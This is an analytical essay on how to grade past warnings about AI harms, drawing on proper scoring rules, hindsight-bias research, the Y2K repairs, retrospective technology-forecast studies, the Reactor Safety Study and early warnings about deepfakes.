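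He also tested how quickly different scores identify the better forecaster. Using probabilities derived from the betting odds on 39,343 matches, he treated one forecast as exactly right, drew a result from it at random, and paired it with a wrong forecast taken from another match. He repeated this many times and checked how often each score ranked the set of correct forecasts higher. The log score generally did best. The ranked probability score did worst when the right and wrong forecasts were similar, and about as well as the Brier score when they were less similar.

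This is a real drawback for AI warnings, because there are few events to grade and a less efficient score needs more of them. But in Wheatcroft's experiments one forecaster always knows the true probabilities, which no one who forecasts AI risks does. He leaves to later work which kinds of imperfect forecast a score should prefer. He also accepts that people may want to know something broader than the exact result. A gambler betting only against an away win, he says, should add the probabilities of a home win and a draw and grade that forecast separately. Asking Ana and Ben for the probability of a blackout by any route follows the same approach.

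### Fixing the weights beforehand

Honest forecasters expect their best score whatever the weights are, but the mathematics doesn't determine what the weights should be. In the Brier example, Ana beats Ben only if the class question has more than about 0.64 times the weight of each route question. A grader who sets the weights after seeing the forecasts and the outcome can therefore choose the winner.

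The right distances also depend on what the forecast is for. Schoenfield gives the example of a party that 15 people attend. For a host deciding how many chairs to put out, a forecast of 14 was closer than one of 13. For a host planning a game played in pairs, 13 was closer, because it is also odd. Similarly, an attack by a gang may be very close to an attack by a state for a power company, which would want backup equipment in either case, but not for a diplomat. Douven's *Scoring in Context* also concludes that how to assess probabilities depends heavily on context when some hypotheses are closer to the truth than others.

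Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, goes further and proposes setting the weights after the truth is known, because nobody can tell earlier which answers were close to it. This may suit people looking back on their own beliefs, but it is a bad rule for grading forecasters. Suppose the graders try to be fair to near misses by scoring only the class question when the harm comes by another route, and only the predicted-route question otherwise. The class question then counts only when there has been a blackout, so Ana, who believes the chance of a blackout is 70%, would do best to report 100%. Levinstein (2019), in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, argues more generally that the usual scores stop being proper once the importance of a question varies with what happens.

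Graders can agree on how close the possible outcomes are to each other before they know which one will occur. For example, they can agree that a blackout caused by a gang is closer to one caused by a state than to no blackout. McCutcheon's method requires only those distances. The graders should publish them with the questions, before anyone submits a forecast, along with the formula that turns them into weights. If they can't agree on the distances, they can publish the class and route scores separately and let the power company and the diplomat each use the one they need.

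## How much a match between warning and harm proves

Even when a harm clearly matches a warning, the match may be weak evidence that the person who gave the warning understood the danger. Anyone who issues enough warnings will match something by luck. People also tend to look up old warnings only after a disaster, when knowing the outcome affects how they read them. And a good warning may match no harm because people acted on it.

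### Lucky matches

Suppose someone publishes 20 vague warnings about AI, and each has a 10% chance of matching some later event even if the author knows nothing about the subject. If the matches are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and the average number of matches is two. Five or more would be harder to explain by luck, since the chance of that is only about 4%.

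But warnings about one subject are rarely independent. If the same scandal would match all 20, the chance of at least one match falls to 10%, but 20 matches out of 20 are then no more impressive than one out of one. A grader should group warnings that the same event would fulfill and count each group once.

The 10% is invented, but a grader can estimate the real figure, for example by drawing harms at random from a catalog of AI risks and counting how many match something that happened. If random draws match as often as the author's warnings, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, meaning a match was about as likely whether or not the author understood the danger.

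For forecasts with probabilities, the usual comparison is a skill score:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's loss / baseline's loss)

The loss is the average Brier or log score, and the baseline is a simple or uninformed forecast of the same events. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative number is worse.

When harms are rare, a forecaster's skill score depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose two out of a hundred listed harms occur, and a forecaster gave every one of them a probability of zero. Her Brier score is 0.02. Against a baseline of 50% for every harm, which scores 0.25, her skill is 0.92, so she looks like an expert even though she dismissed every harm. Against a baseline of 2% for every harm, which scores 0.0196, her skill is −0.02.

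Past frequency, adjusted for growth in the use of AI, is a sensible baseline for a harm that happens fairly often. It doesn't work for a harm that has never happened, because a baseline forecast of zero has no loss in a year without the harm, and the forecaster's loss can't be divided by zero. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by giving an event a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* years without one. That is 4.5% after 20 years and 0.5% after 200, so the result depends on when the grader starts counting, which is hard to decide for AI. A better baseline is what reasonably informed people said at the time, such as the median forecast on a public forecasting site. Comparing a forecast with that baseline shows whether the forecaster knew something that others didn't.

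Graders should also avoid calculating skill separately for each question. With a 2% baseline, the baseline's Brier score is 0.96 if the harm happens and 0.0004 if it doesn't, so dividing the forecaster's loss by the baseline's multiplies it by 2,500 whenever nothing happens. Someone who believed the chance was 30% would get the best expected score by reporting about 0.02%. Averaging both losses over many questions before dividing greatly reduces this problem. Subtracting the forecaster's loss from the baseline's, instead of dividing, removes it.

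### Grading only after disasters

After the 2008 financial crisis, journalists sought out the economists who had predicted it, and one headline in The Guardian was "He told us so." *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) criticizes this practice because if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy.

They demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a part that a forecaster could know and a larger part that was pure chance. One imaginary forecaster always predicted the knowable part, which is the best anyone could do. Another always predicted the long-run average of zero. The third, whom they called the extremist, always predicted 2.5 more than the knowable part, although only about one outcome in 20 was above 1.64. The table shows each forecaster's average squared error, where lower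 is better.

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist did ten times worse than the best forecaster overall but came first on the highest outcomes. Chance had pushed most of those outcomes up, so even someone who knew everything knowable predicted too low, and the extremist's exaggeration happened to correct for this. When the researchers made the outcomes much more predictable, the best forecaster won on the extreme cases too. AI harms are hard to predict, so people who grade warnings about them probably have to worry about this problem.

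The same thing happened with real forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The statistical model that did best over the whole period did worse than a simpler one in every comparison limited to roughly the most extreme tenth of quarters. On those quarters, all four models also seemed to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter, which is good evidence that the grading was flawed.

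People seem to respond to this incentive, or at least to benefit from it. Lerch and colleagues cite Denrell and Fang, who found that, among economists surveyed by the Wall Street Journal, those who were better at predicting extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. Forecasters can also suffer for missing a disaster. An earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, and a court later convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter. The scientists won their appeal, but a seismologist who had predicted an earthquake every month would never have been tried. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the resulting temptation to predict disasters, since a false alarm does the forecaster no harm if nobody checks it, while a hit can bring great personal benefit.

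The remedy is to fix a list of AI warnings, such as every dated warning in a particular set of reports, before looking at any outcomes, and then grade the whole list, including the warnings about harms that never came. The grader can select warnings by their content, for example by grading only those with a stated probability above 50%, but not by what happened afterward. The same rule applies to skeptics who collect failed predictions of doom.

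A grader who cares mainly about catastrophes may want to give them extra weight. Lerch and colleagues tested proper scoring rules that do this and found they were generally not much better than ordinary rules at identifying the better forecast. When the sample had few or no extreme events, the weighted rules tended to favor whoever had given such events the lower probability. Ordinary rules also favor the most dismissive forecaster until a catastrophe occurs. A decade without one is real evidence against someone who said 60%, but it barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%.

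### Knowing how it turned out

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff studied how much knowing an outcome changes people's view of how likely it was. In experiments first published in 1975 and reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), people read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some were not told how the event ended. The others read an extra sentence saying that one of the four outcomes had happened, whether or not it had.

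In one group of students, those who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, across different events and groups, people who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability than those who weren't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Trying to ignore the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as if they hadn't known what happened, the average increase was still 9.2 points. When he asked another group to guess the answers of students who hadn't known the outcome, the increase was 8.7 points. This last task is closest to grading a warning, because a grader has to judge how things looked to someone else at the time.

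Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British had won rated that fact 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, higher than anything else in the passage, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Similarly, a grader who knows that sexual deepfakes have spread may give too much weight to one line about harassment in a long, old report on election interference.

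The evidence for hindsight bias is extensive but not entirely consistent. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, noted that it had appeared in more than 800 papers. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study. The successful one had 890 participants and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failed ones, by Seda and colleagues (2025), also titled *Hindsight Bias*, had 431 participants in Brazil and found an effect of only 0.12 when all the comparisons were pooled. The two failed studies may not be independent, since both included an added test of depressive symptoms and their results are reported in almost the same words. Lehner and colleagues found no sign of the bias in their readers of intelligence documents.

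The bias is probably real, but its size in any particular grading exercise is uncertain, and it could push a grade in either direction. A harm that seems obvious afterwards can make a vague warning look clearer than it was, or a good warning look unremarkable.

Blind grading is an easy precaution. One person removes names and other details that would identify the warnings' authors. Someone who hasn't read the warnings writes short descriptions of what happened. At least two graders then decide separately which descriptions match which warnings, and they publish how often they agreed. Mixing in some invented incidents gives a rough estimate of how often warnings match by luck. If the graders match 15% of the warnings to invented incidents, the estimate is 15%.

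This works better against favoritism than against hindsight. The graders will recognize famous warnings, and they can't forget what has happened since.

### "Right harm, wrong route"

Forecasters have their own reasons to read old predictions generously. When their forecasts failed, Tetlock's experts said that they had been almost right, had made the right mistake, or were wrong only on timing. They also said that the conditions they had attached to the forecast were never met, or that an outside shock had upset everything. Others said that politics was too unpredictable for anyone to forecast, or that unlikely things sometimes happen.

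These defenses are hard to dismiss because each is sometimes true. For example, events forecast at 90% should fail to happen one time in ten. But an expert who may use any of these defenses after any failure can never be shown to be wrong, and people are much less likely to ask whether their successes were "almost wrong."

"Right harm, wrong route" can easily be the same kind of excuse. Whether it is fair depends mostly on what the forecaster said beforehand. Ana, in the previous section, gave a blackout by any route a 70% chance. She deserves credit if a gang causes one, and her score for forecasting the harm class already includes it. Someone who predicted an attack by a state and argued that gangs lacked the skill to carry one out does not deserve that credit, because the gang has disproved part of the argument.

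Many warnings leave it unclear whether the route they name is an example or part of the prediction. An author might write that "attackers, for example a hostile state," will use AI to black out a city. The grader can look at what the author recommended. If the advice was to buy generators, the author was probably thinking about blackouts in general, and the state was only an example. If it was to expel foreign diplomats, the state was central to the warning. The grader should also ask whether the author would let a rival defend a failed prediction by saying that the route was only an example.

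The claim that a warning was "wrong only on timing" needs similar care, because a warning without a deadline can never be proved wrong. A forecaster who thinks the harm is still coming can set a new deadline and probability. The grader can score that as a new forecast, but the original miss should stay on the record.

### Did the year 2000 repairs avert a disaster?

Some warnings fail to come true because people heed them. The best-known case is Y2K, the Year 2000 problem. Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save space, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. People predicted power cuts, lost bank records and grounded aircraft. Governments and companies spent about $300 billion on preparations, according to The Conversation, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. Afterwards, "everyone claimed victory," Quiggin wrote in *Y2K*.

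The computer scientist Martyn Thomas, who had led Y2K services at the consultancy Deloitte, defends the repairs. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), he describes serious faults that companies found in tests. In 1997 Chrysler shut a car plant and set its clocks to December 31, 1999. The security system wouldn't let anybody in or out, and the payroll time clocks failed. In an article for Gulf Times, Thomas adds that 10% of Visa's card machines couldn't handle cards that expired after 1999, and that a fault would have stopped Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing.

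The economist John Quiggin thinks most of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), he accepts that the repairs prevented some relatively minor problems, but argues that countries which did little had hardly any trouble either. Italy's official Y2K body didn't meet until February 1999, and Eastern Europe largely ignored the problem. Western governments and business groups advised people not to travel to some of these places, but nothing much happened there. He also points out that consultants had expected about a third of the failures to occur during 1999, but no critical system was reported to have failed that year.

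Both men have a stake in the answer, since Thomas sold the repairs and Quiggin had criticized them in newspaper columns before 2000. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) and Newsday both give the usual reply to Quiggin, that other countries depended less on computers. He considers this absurd for Italy. Others have said that less prepared countries benefited from American work on the problem. That is plausible for software that companies everywhere bought from the same suppliers, but less so for programs written for one firm.

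The comparison with Italy seems to be the best evidence either side has, and it favors Quiggin on the main question. The repairs probably prevented a great many real faults, but even without them, the predicted collapse probably wouldn't have happened. *Why The Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (2017) supports this reading. People at a conference on the subject were surprised by how few disruptions there had been, and fewer of the computers built into other equipment turned out to be vulnerable than experts had feared.

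A grader could give the Y2K warnings credit for claiming that date faults were widespread, but much less for claiming that the faults would bring down the economy. AI companies' precautions make warnings hard to grade in the same way. In 2019, for example, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse.

### When a harm moves elsewhere

A precaution may also block one route to a harm, only for the harm to arrive by another. Criminologists call this displacement, and have studied it because burglars who meet a better lock may go next door. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to make particular crimes harder to commit. They found displacement in 26% of their observations, and benefits spreading beyond the project's target in 27%. Where crime did move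 to other areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction the project achieved.

Displacement is therefore a real possibility, but a grader shouldn't assume it. Someone who says that their warning only diverted a harm should be able to show that the harm declined on the predicted route after people took precautions, and that the same sort of offender then switched to the other route. The warnings about election deepfakes fail this test because the teenagers who use nudify apps are a different sort of offender from intelligence officers trying to sway an election. Displacement may be more common with AI than with burglary, because an attacker online can often change methods quickly and cheaply, but these crime studies can't establish whether it is.

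### Forecasts that depend on a precaution

Forecasters can allow for prevention by giving two probabilities of harm, one if people take a precaution and one if they don't. The grader scores the forecast for what people actually did and voids the other.

Suppose that in 1998 two experts both gave serious disruption a 2% chance if companies repaired their computers. Without the repairs, the first expert put the chance at 60% and the second at 3%. Companies made the repairs and there was no serious disruption, so both experts get a Brier score of 0.0004. Whether the repairs were worth paying for depended on what would have happened without them, but graders can't score those forecasts directly. The first expert could also have exaggerated the 60% to get the repairs made, and the score would be the same.

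The gap between the two probabilities may not measure the precaution's effect either. The companies with the oldest and worst software may have been the most likely to repair it. They might then have had more trouble than companies that did nothing, even if the repairs worked well.

Graders can learn something about what would have happened if people had acted differently. They can compare similar places that did and didn't act, as Quiggin did with Italy. If the precaution is minor, an organization can leave it out in a few randomly chosen cases, so that forecasters know a grader may score either their forecast with the precaution or their forecast without it. An organization can also test its systems before repairing them. According to Thomas, the food company Kraft tested 832 factory controllers and found that 10% used dates and that 4% of those, or about three controllers, would have had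 problems in 2000. Before 2000 arrived, a grader could have scored an expert's forecast of how many controllers would fail without repairs.

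## How past technology forecasts were graded

Researchers have checked hundreds of old technology forecasts to see which came true. The hit rates they found vary widely, partly because some forecasters were better than others and partly because the graders followed very different rules, especially for near misses.

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts mark each one. Muehlhauser (2016) describes the marks in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. They ran from "Bingo," for a remarkable prediction that had come true, through "Okay," "Not Yet" and "Oops," to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

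*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) graded forecasts from many sources. A forecast counted as a hit if the event missed the predicted date by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 passed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy commissioned, used the same rule for forecasts of ten years or more about technology, population, the economy and other subjects.

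In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected predictions about the weapons of 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, including a novel. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) recruited volunteers to grade the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009. A separate group graded the same predictions through Youtopia, a volunteering site.

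| Study | Forecasts graded | Graders | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 8 experts | Average mark of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Analysts | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | Analysts | Same | About 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 10 US Army scientists | Average of marks from 0 to 1 | 76% |
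| Armstrong | 172 | 9 volunteers; Youtopia group | "True" or "weakly true" | 42%; 30% |

### When something else did the job

Sometimes people got what a forecaster had predicted, but from a different technology. The wording of the forecast seems to have determined how many of these cases were graded. Kahn and Wiener predicted cheap, high-capacity communication around the world, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes." Albright's judges rated this among the four best forecasts on the list. Because of the "perhaps," it would have been just as correct if copper wire had carried all the traffic. Kahn and Wiener also predicted that people would use nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and generating power. People still do all three, but without nuclear explosives, and the judges rated this forecast among the four worst.

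A technology can also become possible without anyone wanting it. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, looked back at the Hudson Institute's forecasts and remarked that automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible, "but we don't want them." A grader would mark the forecast true if the test was whether engineers could build such a store, but false if it was where people shop.

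Kott and Perconti graded forecasts by whether engineers could build the predicted technology. They counted a prediction as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a tested prototype, a product on sale or a system in use, even experimentally. They didn't require use in combat because that depends on whether there is a war. They also favored partial credit for a technology that performs one of two predicted functions when armies no longer want the other. This approach is sensible if the forecasts are meant to guide research spending. But under a similar rule, a warning about election deepfakes would count as true as soon as somebody made a convincing fake in a laboratory.

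Mullins's team excluded forecasts of the form "Because of X, Y will happen," since they considered such claims impossible to verify. That made grading easier, but the study can't show how well forecasters predict causes, which graders of AI warnings often want to know.

Kurzweil predicted that there would be a lot of remote learning by 2019, and it arrived in 2020 because of Covid-19. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* instructed volunteers to ignore the pandemic's effects and judge only what was true in 2019, so nobody had to decide whether remote learning caused by a virus would count. One commenter thought the prediction would have failed even if it did, because Kurzweil had described remote learning as a normal part of life and the pandemic made it common only temporarily.

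Generous readers can credit a forecast with predicting an invention that only loosely fits the function it described. Some people say the designer Buckminster Fuller predicted Bitcoin, because he said in an interview that the world would adopt a realistic accounting system for wealth, based on energy. They connect this to Bitcoin because computers use energy to produce bitcoins. Luu, a blogger who graded the records of well-known futurists, listened to the whole interview and found that Bitcoin had almost nothing in common with the system Fuller described.

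### Partial credit and missed deadlines

In the military study, the hit rate depended on the threshold. Of the 81 predictions, 59 (73%) were more than half true and 66 (81%) were at least half true. The average mark was 76%. Partial credit mattered little because 71 of the predictions got either 0 or 1.

Kott and Perconti also calculated a rate of 89% by counting every prediction that described an area of significant progress and active research. This test is too easy. Armies can spend decades researching a weapon that never works, and a forecaster could pass by listing what armies were already researching. The list of predictions also includes one that an aerial gunship would carry an electromagnetic gun and another that no ground or air platform would have one. At least one of those had to be wrong, but checking only for progress and active research can't show which.

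Deadlines affected the success rate more than partial credit did. Mullins statistically analyzed 423 forecasts, after removing 12 with extreme timing errors. Adding up the study's tables shows that 152 (36%) came true within the allowed period and 236 (56%) came true at some point. A grader who excused forecasts that were wrong only on timing would therefore judge the record fairly good instead of poor.

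A looser deadline also makes random guesses more likely to succeed. Mullins estimated that they would succeed 21% of the time with the 30% margin, but 60% of the time if the margin were as long as the forecast itself. Forecasts by expert panels succeeded only 17% of the time with the 30% margin. Mullins nevertheless concluded that every forecasting method beat guessing. The test couldn't show this, because it could only detect methods that were worse than guessing. In the appendix, which uses slightly different counts, the expert panels did significantly worse than guessing.

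Averaging the judges' marks can also make grading stricter than it looks. If seven of Albright's eight judges marked a forecast "Okay," worth 2, and the eighth marked it "Not Yet," worth 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. It could pass only if another judge thought it remarkable enough for a "Bingo." Because the scale combined whether a prediction came true with how impressive it was, a correct forecast was more likely to fail if it was dull than if it was surprising.

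Graders disagreed about hedged forecasts too. Mullins's team excluded forecasts that something "may" or "could" happen and treated those that said "probably" as firm predictions. Kott and Perconti turned statements that a technology might be possible by 2020, given enough progress, into statements that it would be available. This probably made the forecasters look worse than they were, since Kott and Perconti graded them on claims they had avoided making.

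The hit rate depends on how a grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted these as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Someone who treated them as a single prediction about intelligent roads would have marked it false.

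### How far graders agreed

Albright's judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true. According to Muehlhauser, they agreed most on clearly worded items, such as satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and least on ambiguous ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit."

Army scientists sometimes disagreed even about fairly concrete predictions. Of the eight who graded the prediction that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, six marked it entirely true and one marked it not true at all. Kott and Perconti considered the overall agreement high. Where opinions differed, they chose the prevailing one and gave special consideration to the experts who knew the field best. That is reasonable, but it means the final marks depended partly on the two researchers' own judgment. They were the chief scientist and the director of the Army Research Laboratory,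 and had an interest in showing that long-term forecasts are useful.

Armstrong gave the volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions unusually good instructions. He told them not to give ambiguous predictions the benefit of the doubt, and to ask whether someone in 1999 could have profited from believing each one. He also allowed the predictions two extra years. Even so, his volunteers marked 42% of the predictions true or weakly true, while the Youtopia group marked only 30%. The Youtopia volunteers could choose which predictions to grade, and nobody told them to ignore the neighboring ones, so differences of opinion may not explain the whole gap.

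In the later round, 34 volunteers graded Kurzweil's 105 predictions for 2019, again on a five-point scale. Their marks for the same prediction had an average standard deviation of about 0.97 points. Marks spread evenly over the scale would have had a standard deviation of 1.4, so the volunteers agreed only moderately. They were unanimous on five predictions, all of which they marked false.

Kurzweil counted 127 of 147 of his own predictions as correct, or 86%. Luu found only 7% accurate on a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited in support of the 86%. The lists weren't identical, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but differences between the lists can hardly explain so large a gap. Luu attributes much of Kurzweil's inaccuracy to "rounding up," meaning that Kurzweil interpreted the facts to fit his theory of accelerating growth.

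Readers can act only on what an author wrote. If most careful readers took a prediction to mean something that didn't happen, it was a bad prediction for them, even when the author correctly replies that they misunderstood it.

### Whether this record says much about long-range forecasting

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy, found it hard to learn much from any of this work. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) gives several reasons. Many old forecasts are too vague. For example, forecasters in 1964 predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could be true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Other forecasts are precise, but nobody collected the data needed to check them. Mullins's team found 761 forecasts clear enough to assess but could verify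 only 57% of them.

Muehlhauser also points out that forecasters seldom stated probabilities, and that there is usually no baseline to show how hard a forecast was. He finds the random-guess baselines in the Fye and Mullins studies unconvincing. Forecasters often had little reason to be accurate, since few expected anyone to check. The studies also weren't experiments, so they can't establish why some forecasts did better. Even a good study might not apply to the forecasts a grantmaker needs.

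Kahn and Wiener are a partial exception because they gave rough probabilities. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their main list, and they gave roughly even odds, "give or take a factor of five," to a separate list of less likely innovations. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each item on the main list a chance of more than 83%. If they gave each one 90%, and 45% came true, their average Brier score was 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

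Kott and Perconti are more optimistic. They conclude that long-term technology forecasts can be quite accurate, but they had no baseline either. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, tried to simplify the problem by asking the consultancy Arb Research to grade Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had thought seriously about technologies somewhat like AI and weren't famous merely for having guessed right. Leech (2022) concluded in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance* that their nonfiction predictions "weren't great, but weren't terrible either." Choosing forecasters this way reduces selection bias, but the predictions still lack probabilities.

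Muehlhauser seems right that the overall hit rates mean little. Comparisons within a study are more informative, because the same graders applied the same rules. Albright's judges found about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications correct, but fewer than half in other fields. The Army scientists gave predictions about sensing, cyberwarfare and command an average score of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and protection. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others. Albright's explanation is that computing costs were already falling steadily in 1967. If so, AI forecasters may have an advantage in predicting what systems will be able to do, but that doesn't mean they can predict how people will use them.

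### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) is a better comparison for AI warnings because it put probabilities on a danger. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the work for the federal government. His team modeled two American power plants with event trees. Each tree starts with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that accident. The team added up the probabilities of the branches that ended in a meltdown and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. They expected most meltdowns to kill few or no people nearby.

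Until then, regulators had worried mainly about a sudden break in one of the largest cooling pipes. Rasmussen's team found that more of the risk came from small leaks, human error and "transients," which are disturbances such as an interruption in the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor.

In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis examined the study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The group approved of the method and wanted regulators to use it more. But it concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty, partly because of poor data and weak treatment of failures with a common cause. It couldn't tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a meltdown was too high or too low. It also complained that regulators were paying too little attention to transients, small leaks and human error. In January 1979 the commission announced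 that it no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable.

Two months later, on March 28, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor, in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and for more than two hours the operators didn't realize that coolant was escaping through it. A reading on another instrument made them think the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The containment building held most of the radioactive material, and a presidential commission expected the release to cause so few cancers, if any, that nobody would ever detect them.

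Defenders of the study could point out that the accident combined a transient, a small leak and human error, all dangers that Rasmussen's team had emphasized. The team had even considered a relief valve sticking open. The low toll also fit their expectation that most meltdowns would do little harm to the public. Critics could reply that a meltdown had occurred remarkably soon for something supposed to be so rare. They could add that the team had mostly modeled operators failing to take necessary actions, whereas these operators had turned down a working safety system.

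The choice between these verdicts depends heavily on whether the accident is described as a small leak or a meltdown. American reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. The team put the frequency of the smallest class of pipe leaks at about one in 1,000 reactor-years, which implies a 33% chance of at least one in that time. Its estimate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years implies a chance of only 2%. If the accident counts as a small leak, it was no great surprise. The presidential commission largely took this view, writing that the study gave reason to expect such an accident. If it counts as a meltdown, the forecast's log score is 3.9, much worse than the 1.1 it gets for a small leak.

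A single accident can't prove the meltdown estimate wrong, but it is fairly strong evidence against it. If meltdowns were ten times as frequent as the team thought, the chance of at least one would have been 18%, about nine times what the team's estimate implied. The reactor came from a different manufacturer than the ones the team had modeled, and its relief valve tended to open more readily. These differences partly excuse the team, but they also support the Lewis group's complaint about uncertainty, because people had applied the estimate to American reactors in general.

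The study probably deserves a good grade for identifying the dangers and a poor one for the confidence of its numbers. The Lewis group reached much the same judgment six months before the accident, so it doesn't depend on hindsight. The study would also have been a useful guide to precautions. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was running at low power and the core survived. Better training on small leaks might have prevented the later accident, even if nobody could trust the figure of one in 20,000.

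### Inventions and harms

Most of the forecasts in the retrospective studies were about inventions or trends, so their hit rates are a bad guide to how often AI warnings will come true. Companies and governments usually try to make a promising invention work, but they try to prevent a harm. Vanston, the chairman of the forecasting firm Technology Futures, argues that the best forecasts often fail because decision makers act to prevent the predicted outcome. A predicted invention that never appears is therefore clearer evidence of a bad forecast than a predicted harm that never happens.

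Inventions also tend to remain available once they exist, so someone who predicted a working translation device for 2010 can point to one in 2020 and claim to have been ten years early. A harm may be temporary or happen only once, and people who prepared for it at the wrong time may have wasted their money. How a harm comes about can also matter more than how a technology works. A caller doesn't care whether a satellite or a cable carries the conversation, but a power company's defenses against a foreign state may not stop a careless operator from causing the same outage.

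The methods used to grade past technology forecasts apply better to AI risk warnings than the forecasts' hit rates do. Outsiders should do the grading, because forecasters can be too generous to themselves, as Kurzweil was when he graded his own predictions 86% correct. The graders should publish their individual marks before anyone resolves disagreements between them. They should also report how many warnings came true as written and on time, separately from those that came true late or in part.

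Graders should also list the harms that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti left unpredicted technologies out of their count, but they considered failing to foresee one just as serious as predicting one that never appears. With AI warnings, missing a harm may be the more serious failure, because a hit rate calculated only from the warnings people gave can be high even if nobody predicted the worst harm.

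## Warnings about fake media and cyberattacks

Some well-known warnings about the misuse of AI are now about eight years old, long enough to grade. One of the broadest is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which twenty-six researchers wrote after a workshop at Oxford. They expected AI to let more people carry out familiar attacks, more often and against more targets, and to make some new kinds of attack possible. They also expected these attacks to be unusually effective, finely targeted and hard to trace, and often to exploit weaknesses in AI systems. All of these predictions were conditional on a lack of adequate defenses.

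The report also contains short fictional scenarios. In one, a cleaning robot with a bomb inside kills a German finance minister. Brundage and colleagues wrote that the scenarios were not "definitive forecasts," so a grader shouldn't count it against them that no such assassination happened. The report has no real deadline. It covers technologies that existed in 2018 or were plausible within five years, but that isn't a prediction that attacks would happen within five years. It excludes unintended harms, so an AI system acting without instruction counts neither for nor against it.

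### Who had warned about sexual deepfakes?

The word "deepfake" comes from pornography. In late 2017, Reddit users began to put celebrities' faces into sex videos. Brundage and colleagues noticed this while they were writing and gave it a paragraph, but they treated the videos as an early sign that people would stop trusting what they saw. They didn't discuss the harm to the women, so they mentioned what turned out to be a very common use of the technology without warning about it.

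The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron did warn about sexual deepfakes. Their law-review article, *Deep Fakes*, discusses them well before it gets to elections. One of their examples is a man who made a video of a girl from his high school, using about 380 photos from her social media accounts. They predicted that most victims would be female, that some creators would want to terrorize them, and that victims might have trouble finding work. They also expected easy tools to reach people with no technical skill.

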